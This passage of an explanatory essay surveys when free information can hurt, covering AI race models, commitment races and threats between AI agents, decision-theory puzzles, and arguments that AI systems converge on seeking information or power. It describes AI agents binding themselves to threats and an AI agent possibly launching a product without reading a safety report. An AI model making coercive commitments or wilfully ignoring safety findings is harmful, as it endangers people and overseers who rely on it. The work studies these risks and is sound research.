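How much harm this does depends heavily on the other settings. In the limit where the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent in this example, whether information is private or public. If µ were 3 instead of 1.44, the risk would be 13 per cent with private information and 27 per cent with public information.

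Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each state bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness and so takes less care. When the winner and loser contribute equally to safety, enmity is 0.9 and no state knows its own or its rival's capability, states that were already falling short of full precautions cut their safety by a further 45 per cent.

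*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft, applied the model specifically to AI. If developers can reach transformative AI by scaling up known methods, a small lead may be decisive, and hiding it could reduce the risk. If they are still searching among many possible methods, openness is safer. In *information in risky technology races*, a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

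The published paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet production of long-range missiles, apparently hoping that the US would give up the race. The US could not check the claim, feared it was behind and built missiles faster. By 1961 the US had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite, the US was close behind and sped up its own programme. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. These cases fit the model, but they were hand-picked and are too few to test it.

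*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds, and found that falling behind led them to develop unsafely. This resembles the behaviour of the weak team that cuts corners. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a competitor that sees it is behind will stop taking risks, although the models predict that only when the gap is large.

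### Seeing whether a rival slows down

In both models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once. Real developers work for years and can respond to one another, so information about a rival has a second use. A company may be willing to slow down if it can see that its rival has slowed down too.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain limit, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profit from getting further ahead. A firm that stops at this limit knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

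If the news travels too slowly, a firm that stops gives its rival a long head start. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, one that makes disaster certain. If firms fear strongly enough that a rival is irrational and will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

However, more transparency does not always help. When firms trust each other moderately, faster news about each other can lead each to wait for the other to stop first. This removes the equilibrium where both stop at once, although even faster news restores it.

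In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed pacing the frontier, or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research.

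Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if they raced, and by 2 per cent if they kept pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off keeping pace together whenever that risk is above 2 per cent a year. Each may still want to race ahead alone, because that would take profits from the other. They will continue to keep pace only if the other firm's likely response makes racing ahead unattractive.

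AI companies often have more capable systems internally than the ones they have released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is consistent with the earlier finding that public information can be dangerous. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners in a one-off race, but in a longer race, seeing a rival's progress also lets a team reward restraint.

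### Chicken

AI agents that negotiate or compete with one another may face a different kind of race, in which each tries to be first to make a binding commitment. The game of Chicken shows why. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

A driver who sees that the other driver has locked her steering wheel can swerve and get −1 or go straight and get −10, so he swerves and she gets 1. If he had been visibly unable to see her wheel, locking it would not have influenced him.

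If neither driver can see what the other does, let *p* be the chance that each goes straight. Going straight is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, and swerving is worth −*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/10. In this equilibrium, each driver's expected payoff is −0.1, and they crash one time in a hundred. If both lock their wheels without seeing each other do it, they crash and each gets −10.

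A driver therefore gains from being the only one who can lock the wheel, but both can lose if both can do it. Suppose that before the game each driver has one chance to lock the wheel, at the same moment, and then sees whether the other did. In the symmetric equilibrium, each locks the wheel about 11 per cent of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is about −0.2, and the chance of a crash doubles to about 2 per cent. Adding a second, earlier chance to lock the wheel lowers the expected payoff to about −0.3. With many such chances, it approaches −1, which is what a driver gets by always giving way.

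### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could get into races of this kind. He considers agents that judge every choice purely by its consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Whichever agent commits first can therefore dictate terms to the other.

A rival can commit "first" without committing earlier in time, because an agent can discover the commitment by thinking carefully about how the rival reasons, as well as by watching what the rival does. If the agent concludes that the rival has committed, its best response is to give way. A rival that foresees this has a reason to commit. The agent may therefore do better to commit before it has thought this through, even though it would then know less about what it was committing to.

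This can go badly wrong even if both agents mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different definitions of fairness. One definition, the Nash solution, maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose each AI could gain at most 100 points, and the Nash solution gives 60 to the first AI and 80 to the second. For each point the first AI gains above 60, the second loses two. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives each about 67. If the first AI has committed to getting 67 and the second to getting 80, no agreement can satisfy both, and they end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

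Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents could see this coming and still not wait, because each one gains by committing a little sooner, even though they would all benefit if everyone waited. People seldom carry out ruinous threats, but he does not find this reassuring, since an AI might be able to bind itself just by changing its own code. However, he is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

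Hasty commitments can also hurt the agent that makes them, because it may misjudge what its rival wants. In Chicken, a driver who locks her steering wheel will crash if the other driver would rather crash than swerve. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who choose learning algorithms for a game they will play many times. The benchmark is a player's Stackelberg value, which is the most she could get by committing to a strategy if the other player responded in his own best interest. In Chicken, this value is 1.

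In every game, a player who knows all the payoffs can reach this value in some equilibrium, but in some games a less informed opponent cannot reach it in any equilibrium. If neither player knows all the payoffs, the one who starts out knowing less may still do better, because she may learn them faster. Knowing what a rival wants therefore often helps an agent choose a good commitment, even though learning that the rival has already committed takes away the agent's chance to commit first.

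*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that a commitment may be credible only if people cannot interfere with it. This gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents, but doing so leaves them less able to step in if two agents make incompatible commitments.

### Would updateless agents avoid the problem?

An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything, whatever it learns later. Some decision theorists argue that such an agent has no reason to avoid information. If it planned to go straight in a game of Chicken, learning that its rival's steering wheel is locked will not make it swerve, so the rival cannot exploit what it knows. The plan can still include responses to new information where those looked useful in advance.

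Whether this works depends on what the agent believed about its rivals at the start. Suppose some rivals are opportunists, who lock their wheels against anyone who would give way but swerve for anyone who would not. The rest always go straight. An agent that always gives way to a locked wheel gets −1 against either type. An agent that always goes straight gets 1 against an opportunist and −10 against the others. Going straight is the better plan if the agent believes that more than 9 in 11 rivals, or about 82 per cent, are opportunists.

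An updateless agent that starts with a figure of 90 per cent will therefore go straight, even if it later learns that its rival will too. By its original beliefs, the plan was worth −0.1 instead of −1, and learning more never made the agent worse off. But if it meets another agent with the same beliefs and plan, they crash. If both had started with a figure of 70 per cent, they would have chosen to give way to a locked wheel.

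A less drastic plan is to punish commitments only some of the time. If an agent goes straight against a locked wheel with a probability of 10 per cent, its rival expects −0.1 from locking the wheel, which is worse than the 0 that each gets if both swerve. This may deter the rival. If it doesn't, the agent expects −1.9 instead of the −1 it would get by swerving. The plan is therefore better than always swerving only if the agent expects it to deter more than about 47 per cent of the rivals who would otherwise lock their wheels, which again depends on the agent's starting beliefs.

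The agent could improve those beliefs by thinking longer before it settles on a plan. But then it may work out what its rival has committed to, and the original problem returns. It also cannot learn everything first and then decide which facts to ignore, because that decision would depend on the facts. Intelligence alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because it may help agents find better ways to exploit one another as well as to cooperate.

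### Making failed bargains less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, published an agenda in April 2026 for preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. The agenda treats a decision to become updateless as one more commitment an AI could make too early.

In the main example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands are incompatible, but this would invite the other to demand more.

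The agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents keep their original demands but arrange for a failed negotiation to do less damage, so they do not have to agree on what is fair.

A renegotiation program is one way to do this. Suppose two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor, and one demands 50 per cent while the other demands 80. Without a deal, each will try to seize control, and one of them will set off a doomsday device. Under a renegotiation program, they make the same demands and fail to agree, but then accept an alternative in which neither uses such a device.

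Another method is a surrogate goal. An AI that could face threats against something it values, such as people's lives, starts to care just as much about preventing something harmless, such as the destruction of a worthless token. If it is just as likely to give in to a threat against the token, an opponent who finds that threat easier to carry out has a reason to make it instead. If the AI refuses and the opponent carries out the threat, only the token is lost.

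Reducing the cost of conflict can leave people worse off if it makes them bolder. Suppose padding on the cars reduces the cost of a crash from 10 to 2. If the drivers still go straight one time in ten, each one's expected loss from crashes falls from 0.1 to 0.02. But in the new equilibrium they go straight half the time, and that loss rises to 0.5. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem and expects agents to accept these arrangements only if taking part does not encourage the others to raise their demands. It has not settled exactly what that requires.

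The group thinks advanced AI systems will probably use such methods without special encouragement, but it worries that someone might rule them out by accident. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI from ever changing its goals without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human was left to approve the change. The agenda proposes tests for such mistakes in current models. It is a research plan and does not yet show how well the methods would work.

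### Sharing information on conditions

Agents can also fail to reach a deal because revealing one useful fact would expose another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example with two countries, North and South, on the brink of war. North offers to divide a disputed territory. South has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war if its army is strong and a 40 per cent chance if it is weak. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the territory by fighting, so a strong South will accept no less than 70 per cent of the territory and a weak South no less than 30 per cent.

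If North thinks South has only a one-in-four chance of being strong, its best choice is to offer South 30 per cent of the territory. A strong South refuses and they fight, which is worth only 10 per cent of the territory to North. An offer of 70 per cent would have avoided the war and left North with 30 per cent. South could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but it keeps them out because they would also discover a weak point that North could attack.

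In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a program that reveals information only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. South's program could disclose South's strength only to a program that will not attack the weak point and will offer 75 per cent to a strong South. North would then get 25 instead of 10, and South 75 instead of 70. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with programs of this kind, players can reach any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to punish her.

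A program's code may reveal the facts the program is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the environment would erase everything inside it.

No current AI system or human institution is transparent enough for the full scheme. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Even willing agents might be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand, because a neural network's commitments may be hard to find among millions of numbers.

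## One agent alone: when looking changes the outcome or one's later choice

In Chicken, a driver who sees a locked steering wheel loses because his rival takes advantage of what he knows. An agent with no rivals can also end up worse off for looking. Savage objected that anyone can ignore what they have seen. This suggests testing whether the agent would be worse off if it looked and then acted exactly as it would have without looking. If so, looking itself did the harm, and Good's theorem does not apply because it assumes that getting the information is harmless. If not, any loss must come from how the agent uses the information. Such a loss would be a real exception, and it can happen only if one of the theorem's other assumptions fails.

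Costello's match and the spoiled crime novel both involve a hidden loss, since the match is burnt and the suspense is gone whatever the agent does next. Bradley and Steele (2016) say in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that, because of this loss, spoilers are not free evidence. Schwarz still counts the novel as a counterexample to Good's theorem. A reader who sees a plot summary learns who the murderer is and that she now knows it. The second fact ruins the book, and Good's proof covers only the first.

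Knowledge is self-undermining when acquiring it destroys the good outcome it was about, as with the match, or leads the agent to make a choice they would have rejected earlier. The real exceptions all involve such a choice.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is William Newcomb's, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. In the version Schwarz calls Newcomb Revelation, the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account.

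| The agent's plan | Chance that the closed box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take only the closed box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Look, then take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Look, then take only the closed box | 99% | $990,000 |

Most agents that look will take both boxes, because whatever they see, the two together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. The predictor foresees this, so the closed box is probably empty. An agent that could look and still leave the $1,000 behind would lose nothing by looking. An updateless agent could do that, although one time in a hundred it would see an empty box and get nothing.

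Decision theorists disagree about whether this is an exception. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* traces the dispute to the states in the expected utility formula. Both sides use the formula and agree that its states must be independent of the agent's acts. In evidential decision theory, this means that an act must not be evidence about the state, while in causal decision theory it means only that the act must not affect the state.

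An evidential agent judges an act by how well things are likely to go, given that it performs the act. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is there. Looking is strong evidence that it isn't, because the agent knows it would take both boxes after looking. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to keep the box shut, and would still pay something if the predictor were right only 51 per cent of the time.

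A causal agent reasons that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and that taking both boxes gains it an extra $1,000 either way. So it takes both and expects $11,000 whether or not it looks. The information has no value to it but does no harm, as Good's theorem implies.

Causal theorists think it is absurd for the evidential agent to refuse to look, since it knows it would do the same thing whatever it saw. David Lewis complained that evidential theory recommends managing the news instead of improving the world. Its defenders reply that agents who manage the news end up with about $990,000, while agents who follow causal theory end up with about $11,000. Causal theorists answer that most people who took both boxes faced an empty one, and none could have got the million by choosing differently. Newcomb's problem is therefore an exception to Good's theorem only if evidential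 theory is right about how to choose.

If it is right, Good's formula for the value of looking gives the wrong answer. Consider an agent that is sure it will leave the box shut and take it alone, and so is 99 per cent confident that the box is full. The formula takes that 99 per cent and combines it with the best choice after each observation, which is to take both:

0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000

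But agents that look and take both average only $11,000, because the weights are wrong for them, as Schwarz points out.

Looking in the closed box doesn't change its contents, so it meets Good's condition that looking must not change the facts. An evidential agent needs the stronger condition that the act of looking must not be evidence of what the box contains.

Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle than "look before you leap". They say an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever this is free. The agent could do this without learning the answer, by instructing a machine that can check. It can always tell the machine to do the same thing whatever the machine finds, so the machine adds options and removes none. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent could safely let such a machine open the opaque box, with instructions to take only that box whatever was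 inside. The agent could not look as safely itself, because it would then do what seemed best at the time.

### Cases that catch causal agents

Causal agents also face troublesome cases. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent will choose between a black box and a white one, and can first look out of the window to check for rain. A reliable predictor has guessed whether the agent will look. If she guessed that it would, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she guessed that it wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent at first considers the two guesses equally likely.

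By those odds, the white box is worth $1 on average and the black box $0.50. An agent that looks outside becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, so it takes the black box. An agent that doesn't look takes the white one. Since a causal agent holds that its looking cannot change what is in the boxes, it expects $0.50 if it looks and $1 if it doesn't. Looking hurts the agent because it learns that it is the sort of agent that looks, and the weather it sees is irrelevant.

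In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes an agent would take if it had no evidence about either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who secretly saw where the dollar went hands the agent a note saying which box it is in. The agent thinks the note is 90 per cent likely to be true. It can expect to get the dollar if it leaves the note unread, but if it reads the note, it will take the named box and expect only $0.90.

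Ignoring the note is harder than Savage's argument implies, because the agent would have to take the box it would have taken without reading the note, and it may no longer be able to tell which one that was. Good's proof fails here because it undervalues the uninformed choice. Before the agent chooses, each box seems equally likely to hold the dollar, so the proof values the choice at $0.50, even though the agent is confident of getting $1.

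Both examples depend on someone who can predict the agent's curiosity or whims, so they will rarely arise by accident. But they show that switching from evidential to causal decision theory is not enough to make Good's theorem hold.

### A later self with different priorities

Self-control problems are much more common, and they need no predictor. Suppose a person will soon be offered a pleasure worth 3 that may cause a harm of 10 later on. At every moment, this person counts anything in the future at half its value. Let *p* be the chance of harm. When the offer comes, the pleasure is immediate and the harm is still in the future, so indulging is worth

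3 − ½ × 10*p* = 3 − 5*p*

This is positive when *p* is below 0.6. Seen from the day before, the pleasure and the harm both lie in the future, so indulging is worth

½ × (3 − 10*p*)

which is positive only when *p* is below 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the later self will indulge and the earlier self wishes it wouldn't.

If the person believes that the chance of harm is 0.65, the later self will abstain, and the earlier self approves. Suppose free news will move the estimate to 0.5 or 0.8, with equal likelihood. The later self still abstains at 0.8 but indulges at 0.5, because indulging is then worth 0.5 to it. The earlier self values that indulgence at −1, so the news lowers its expected payoff by 0.5, and it would rather not know.

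This case violates the assumption that the agent's aims stay fixed. Both selves would welcome a test that could show for certain whether the harm would occur, because the later self would then indulge only when it was safe. But the earlier self should fear news that might put the probability of harm between 0.3 and 0.6.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person with preferences of this kind who can gather free evidence about the harm and stop at any time. They treat the person's successive selves as players in a game. In some equilibria, a self deliberately stops learning. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every such equilibrium is better for all the selves than the one in which they learn everything.

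The plan to avoid the news can hold even at the last minute if the temptation will return. The self about to choose would want to see the news if the temptation came only once, because seeing it is worth 0.25 to that self. But if the same temptation returns tomorrow, tomorrow's self will remember what today's self learned. Today's self then gains 0.25 from looking and loses 0.5 for each later occasion on which the news might lead to indulgence, so a single later occasion is enough to make it decline.

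The result also depends on the person being unable to commit. Someone who could bind their later self to abstain unless the risk was below 0.3 could safely accept any free information. In a review of such models, Brocas and Carrillo (2000) add that strategic ignorance should leave people with systematically biased beliefs about their payoffs.

People also avoid information so that they can indulge. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58 per cent of people ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. The paper suggests that they wanted to avoid guilt. If so, someone who read the calorie count and ate the same meal anyway would enjoy it less, so the information could make people worse off even without changing their choice. This ignorance benefits the present self and harms the later one, which is the opposite of Carrillo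 and Mariotti's case.

### Doubts about one's own judgement

An agent whose aims never change may still worry that it will draw the wrong conclusion from what it learns. In an example from Neth, someone can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A correct call wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she does best not to bet. Before deciding, she can see how the first toss landed, which tells her nothing about the second. But she thinks there is some chance that she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and become 90 per cent sure that the second toss will land the other way. She would then expect to gain $0.70 from a bet that actually loses $0.50 on average. If she puts the chance of this mistake at 10 per cent, seeing the first toss costs her $0.05 on average.

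Usually the information is useful as well as risky. Suppose, adapting another of Neth's examples, that the coin may be biased. After one head, a second head has a probability of two-thirds. A small bet that wins or loses $1 is then worth about $0.33, and a large one that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2. If she overreacts to the first toss and becomes 95 per cent sure, she will choose the large bet. With a probability *ε* of overreacting, seeing the first toss is worth

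⅓(1 − *ε*) − 2*ε*

She should therefore refuse to look if *ε* is above one in seven. If it is 2 per cent, looking is still worth about $0.29.

Neth proves that for any agent with even the slightest doubt about how it will update its beliefs, there is some set of options for which it should refuse free information. The proof assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which option is best. Neth argues that this doubt is rational, because even an agent that has never misjudged evidence cannot be certain that it never will, and any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction. This is a reply to the objection that the agent is only guarding against its own future irrationality, so a fully rational agent would have no such problem.

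Neth's result does not establish how often such refusals are worthwhile. As the biased coin shows, a small doubt matters only when the agent has an option that would be disastrous if it overreacted. Blind grading is a more everyday case. A teacher who covers the names on essays may fear giving too much weight to a student's earlier A, even though that grade is real evidence.

Looking at Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock can leave an agent worse off even when it is certain to update correctly. The clock has a single hand with 60 possible positions, and a glance shows the hand's position only to within one. The agent can buy a bet for $0.60 that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one at the same price that pays $1 if it is even. Before the agent looks, each bet is worth $0.50 to it, so it buys neither.

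Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the agent thinks the even bet is worth about $0.67, buys it and loses. If the hand is at an even position, the agent buys the odd bet and also loses. The agent can foresee that it will lose either way, so it should not look.

The agent cannot see through the trick and bet the other way. To do so, it would have to know that its evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", from which it could work out that the hand was at 53. Nobody can read an unmarked clock that precisely at a glance. The assumption that possible observations never overlap fails here. If the hand were at 52, the agent's evidence would be "51, 52 or 53", which also includes 53.

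Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, in which case Ahmed and Salow have misdescribed the glance. Another objection is that a glance would make the middle position seem the most likely. The example still works if each neighbouring position gets a probability above a quarter, although the price of the bets may have to change. Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem, which looked like common sense, depends on how perception works, a question they do not claim to settle.

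### Attitudes to risk

The remaining exceptions require agents that do not maximise ordinary expected utility with ordinary probabilities. In ordinary expected utility, the agent multiplies each possible improvement in the outcome by its probability. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, the agent may instead multiply it by a function of that probability, such as its square. Squaring makes an uncertain improvement count for less.

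Ahmed and Salow illustrate the consequences with a lottery from the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws a number from 1 to 100. The agent can have $1 million for certain. Or it can take a gamble that pays nothing on a 1, $5 million on a number from 2 to 11, and $1 million on anything higher. Suppose that $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The gamble gives a 99 per cent chance of at least 1 and a 10 per cent chance of 1 more, so an agent that squares probabilities values it at

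0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901

It therefore prefers the certain million, which is worth 1.

Suppose the agent can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay $1 million. If it isn't, the gamble has a 10-in-11 chance of paying $5 million, which the agent values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it will switch to the gamble. Looking therefore amounts to choosing the gamble from the start. The agent values that at less than the certain million, so it refuses to look.

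Critics object that such an agent would pay to avoid a fact it could ignore. According to Neth, Buchak herself considers this a serious drawback of her theory. Ahmed and Salow list several defences. One is that if an agent knows it would switch after looking, it never really had the option of looking and keeping the certain million. Buchak also observes that a little evidence can mislead, and an agent that dislikes risk may reasonably give that danger extra weight. The problem disappears if the agent can stick to its original plan after looking, as some decision theorists think a rational agent would.

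### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Other agents assign an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can accept a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

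Before the agent learns which urn the coin toss selected, the chance of black is exactly one-half, so the bet is worth 1. Once it learns the urn, whichever one it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected payoff anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its worst expected payoff will then turn the bet down and get 0. Beforehand, it would therefore pay almost 1 not to be told the urn.

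Wheeler gives an example in which the unwelcome news is only the result of a fair coin toss. An agent thinks Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent. It must either pay €0.50 or bet €1 at even odds. The bet wins if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if the coin lands tails and Germany loses. Before the agent sees the coin, its chance of winning the bet is exactly one-half, whatever Germany's chances are. The bet therefore costs nothing on average, and the agent prefers it. Once the agent has seen the coin, its chance of winning is anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. At worst the bet would lose €0.80 on average, so the agent pays the €0.50.

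Bradley and Steele accept that a rational agent can have imprecise beliefs, and they blame the rule of judging options by their worst case. They prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option that no alternative clearly beats. Under this rule, an agent who learns which urn it is may either bet or decline. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits doing so. They add that, according to earlier work, no rule for imprecise beliefs does better in this respect.

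Looking can hurt even an agent with exact probabilities if there are infinitely many possibilities. Imagine two whole numbers, each drawn so that every whole number is equally likely. Before seeing either, an agent thinks the two are equally likely to be the larger, so it won't pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if the first is larger. If it looks at the second number and sees a trillion, say, only finitely many numbers are smaller, and infinitely many are larger. It becomes certain that the first number is larger and buys the bet. It would do the same whatever number it saw, so by its original beliefs, looking costs it $0.10 on average.

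The standard reply is to forbid such beliefs with a rule called countable additivity, which requires the probabilities of the individual numbers to add up to 1. Here each number has a probability of zero, so they add up to zero. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), which Neth quotes, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote that the only theory they knew of that never requires or permits paying to avoid free data is Bayesian decision theory with a single probability distribution that obeys this rule. Neth's coin-tossing examples meet these conditions, but the agent still refuses to look because she isn't certain that she will update correctly.

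## Do AI systems tend to seek information? The argument and the measurements

Apart from problems of self-control, a lone agent should refuse free information only in unusual cases, such as those involving a predictor, doubt about one's own judgement or a nonstandard rule for making choices. In ordinary cases information helps, almost regardless of what the agent wants. A driver looking for a hospital and a driver looking for a casino can both use a map. This is the core of the argument that capable AI systems will tend to seek information.

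### The argument from instrumental convergence

In 2008, Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the same idea but disliked the word "drive". He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people do it because staying out of trouble helps with nearly any aim. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Someone who knew nothing about a system's final goals could still predict some of its intermediate ones.

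Bostrom warns in a note that the formal models in which information never has negative value rest on idealisations that often fail in the real world. One is that knowledge has no final value, meaning that the agent wants it only for its uses. Another is that agents are not transparent to one another. This second assumption fails in the card game, where Anna lost because Ben could see that she knew the colour.

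Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to keep gathering information indefinitely. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it would keep counting and testing them unless it had something better to do, because each check would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) makes the argument precise by asking what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and a machine delivers outcome A if the agent calls the coin correctly and outcome B if it doesn't. An agent that cannot look gets A half the time, whatever it says. If it can look, it can guarantee A by calling the coin correctly or B by deliberately calling it wrongly. Agents therefore want to look whether they prefer A or B.

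If there is also a button that delivers a third outcome, C, an agent that likes C best will press it and gain nothing from looking at the coin. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that it gains from looking is two in three. Tarsney assumes that agents pick at random between equally good options, so an agent that likes C best would still look half the time, which raises the overall chance of looking to five in six.

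Free information usually doesn't narrow the range of results an agent can bring about, because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney concludes that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to take free information as to decline it, and more likely if the information widens that range. The proof assumes that each act has the same average result whether or not the agent looked first. This assumption fails in the card game, where always saying "red" is worth 25 to Anna if she hasn't looked, but only 0.5 if Ben has seen her look.

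Tarsney also shows that we often can't use such arguments to predict which of two advantages an agent will choose. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and an agent can either rule one out or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally will rule that one out, while an agent that wants only one outcome will make that one more likely. Without knowing an agent's goals, we likewise can't tell whether it would value a warning or a tip more.

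### Gallow's objection

An agent will not necessarily pursue everything that would help it. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one. Thorstad (2026) likewise writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI assistant might find a colleague's private emails useful and still not read them.

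Gallow tests the argument with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. She is as likely to like one possible world as any other, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the rest. He proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. He finds no general bias towards improving her own mind, acquiring resources or staying alive. She may even be slightly less likely to improve her mind than to choose an alternative, because an agent with random desires tends to prefer acts with predictable results, and Sia cannot foresee what she would choose after the improvement.

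One reply is that this leaves out plans with many steps. Comparing plans two at a time can hide what most of the best plans have in common. Suppose ten closed boxes hold ten different objects, and Sia may read the labels before choosing a box. Reading them lets her take the object she likes best, which is better than a random draw unless she likes all ten equally. Comparing only "read the labels, then take the lamp" with "take the third box without reading" hides this advantage. Half of all random agents would prefer the second plan, because they like the lamp less than an average object.

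Gallow's model also allows Sia to care about how she came by the object, but this hardly changes the result. If her feelings about getting each object with and without reading the labels are drawn independently from the same bell curve, she will still read the labels more than 99 per cent of the time.

Gallow accepts part of this. He finds that Sia will be biased towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, if she sees ten prizes one at a time and can take only one, she will usually let the first go by, because it has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite. But he denies that favouring later choices amounts to a bias towards survival or power. Sia might even play Russian roulette if every round she survived gave her a new choice. His doubts apply less to free information, which helps Sia choose better among options she already has.

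In one of his examples, a version of Newcomb's problem played for paperclips, an agent does avoid information. Like the evidential agent who wants the closed box kept shut, an evidential Sia would rather not learn what the predictor foresaw. She gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and ends up with 9, when she would otherwise expect none.

Sia wants to stay ignorant because of her situation, so agents with very different goals, such as getting staples or money, would want the same in her place. Agents with different goals can therefore converge on avoiding information, just as they can converge on seeking it.

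### Three reasons a report stays unread

These arguments concern agents that maximise expected utility. Thorstad and Tarsney both note that treating AI systems as such agents is a substantial assumption, so finding out what existing systems do requires experiments.

Suppose an AI agent launches a product without opening a free safety report. Its ignorance is strategic only if it had a reason not to look, such as that a bad report would have forced it to cancel the launch. It might instead have had no reason to look, because it would have launched whatever the findings were. Or it might have had good reason to look but never noticed the report.

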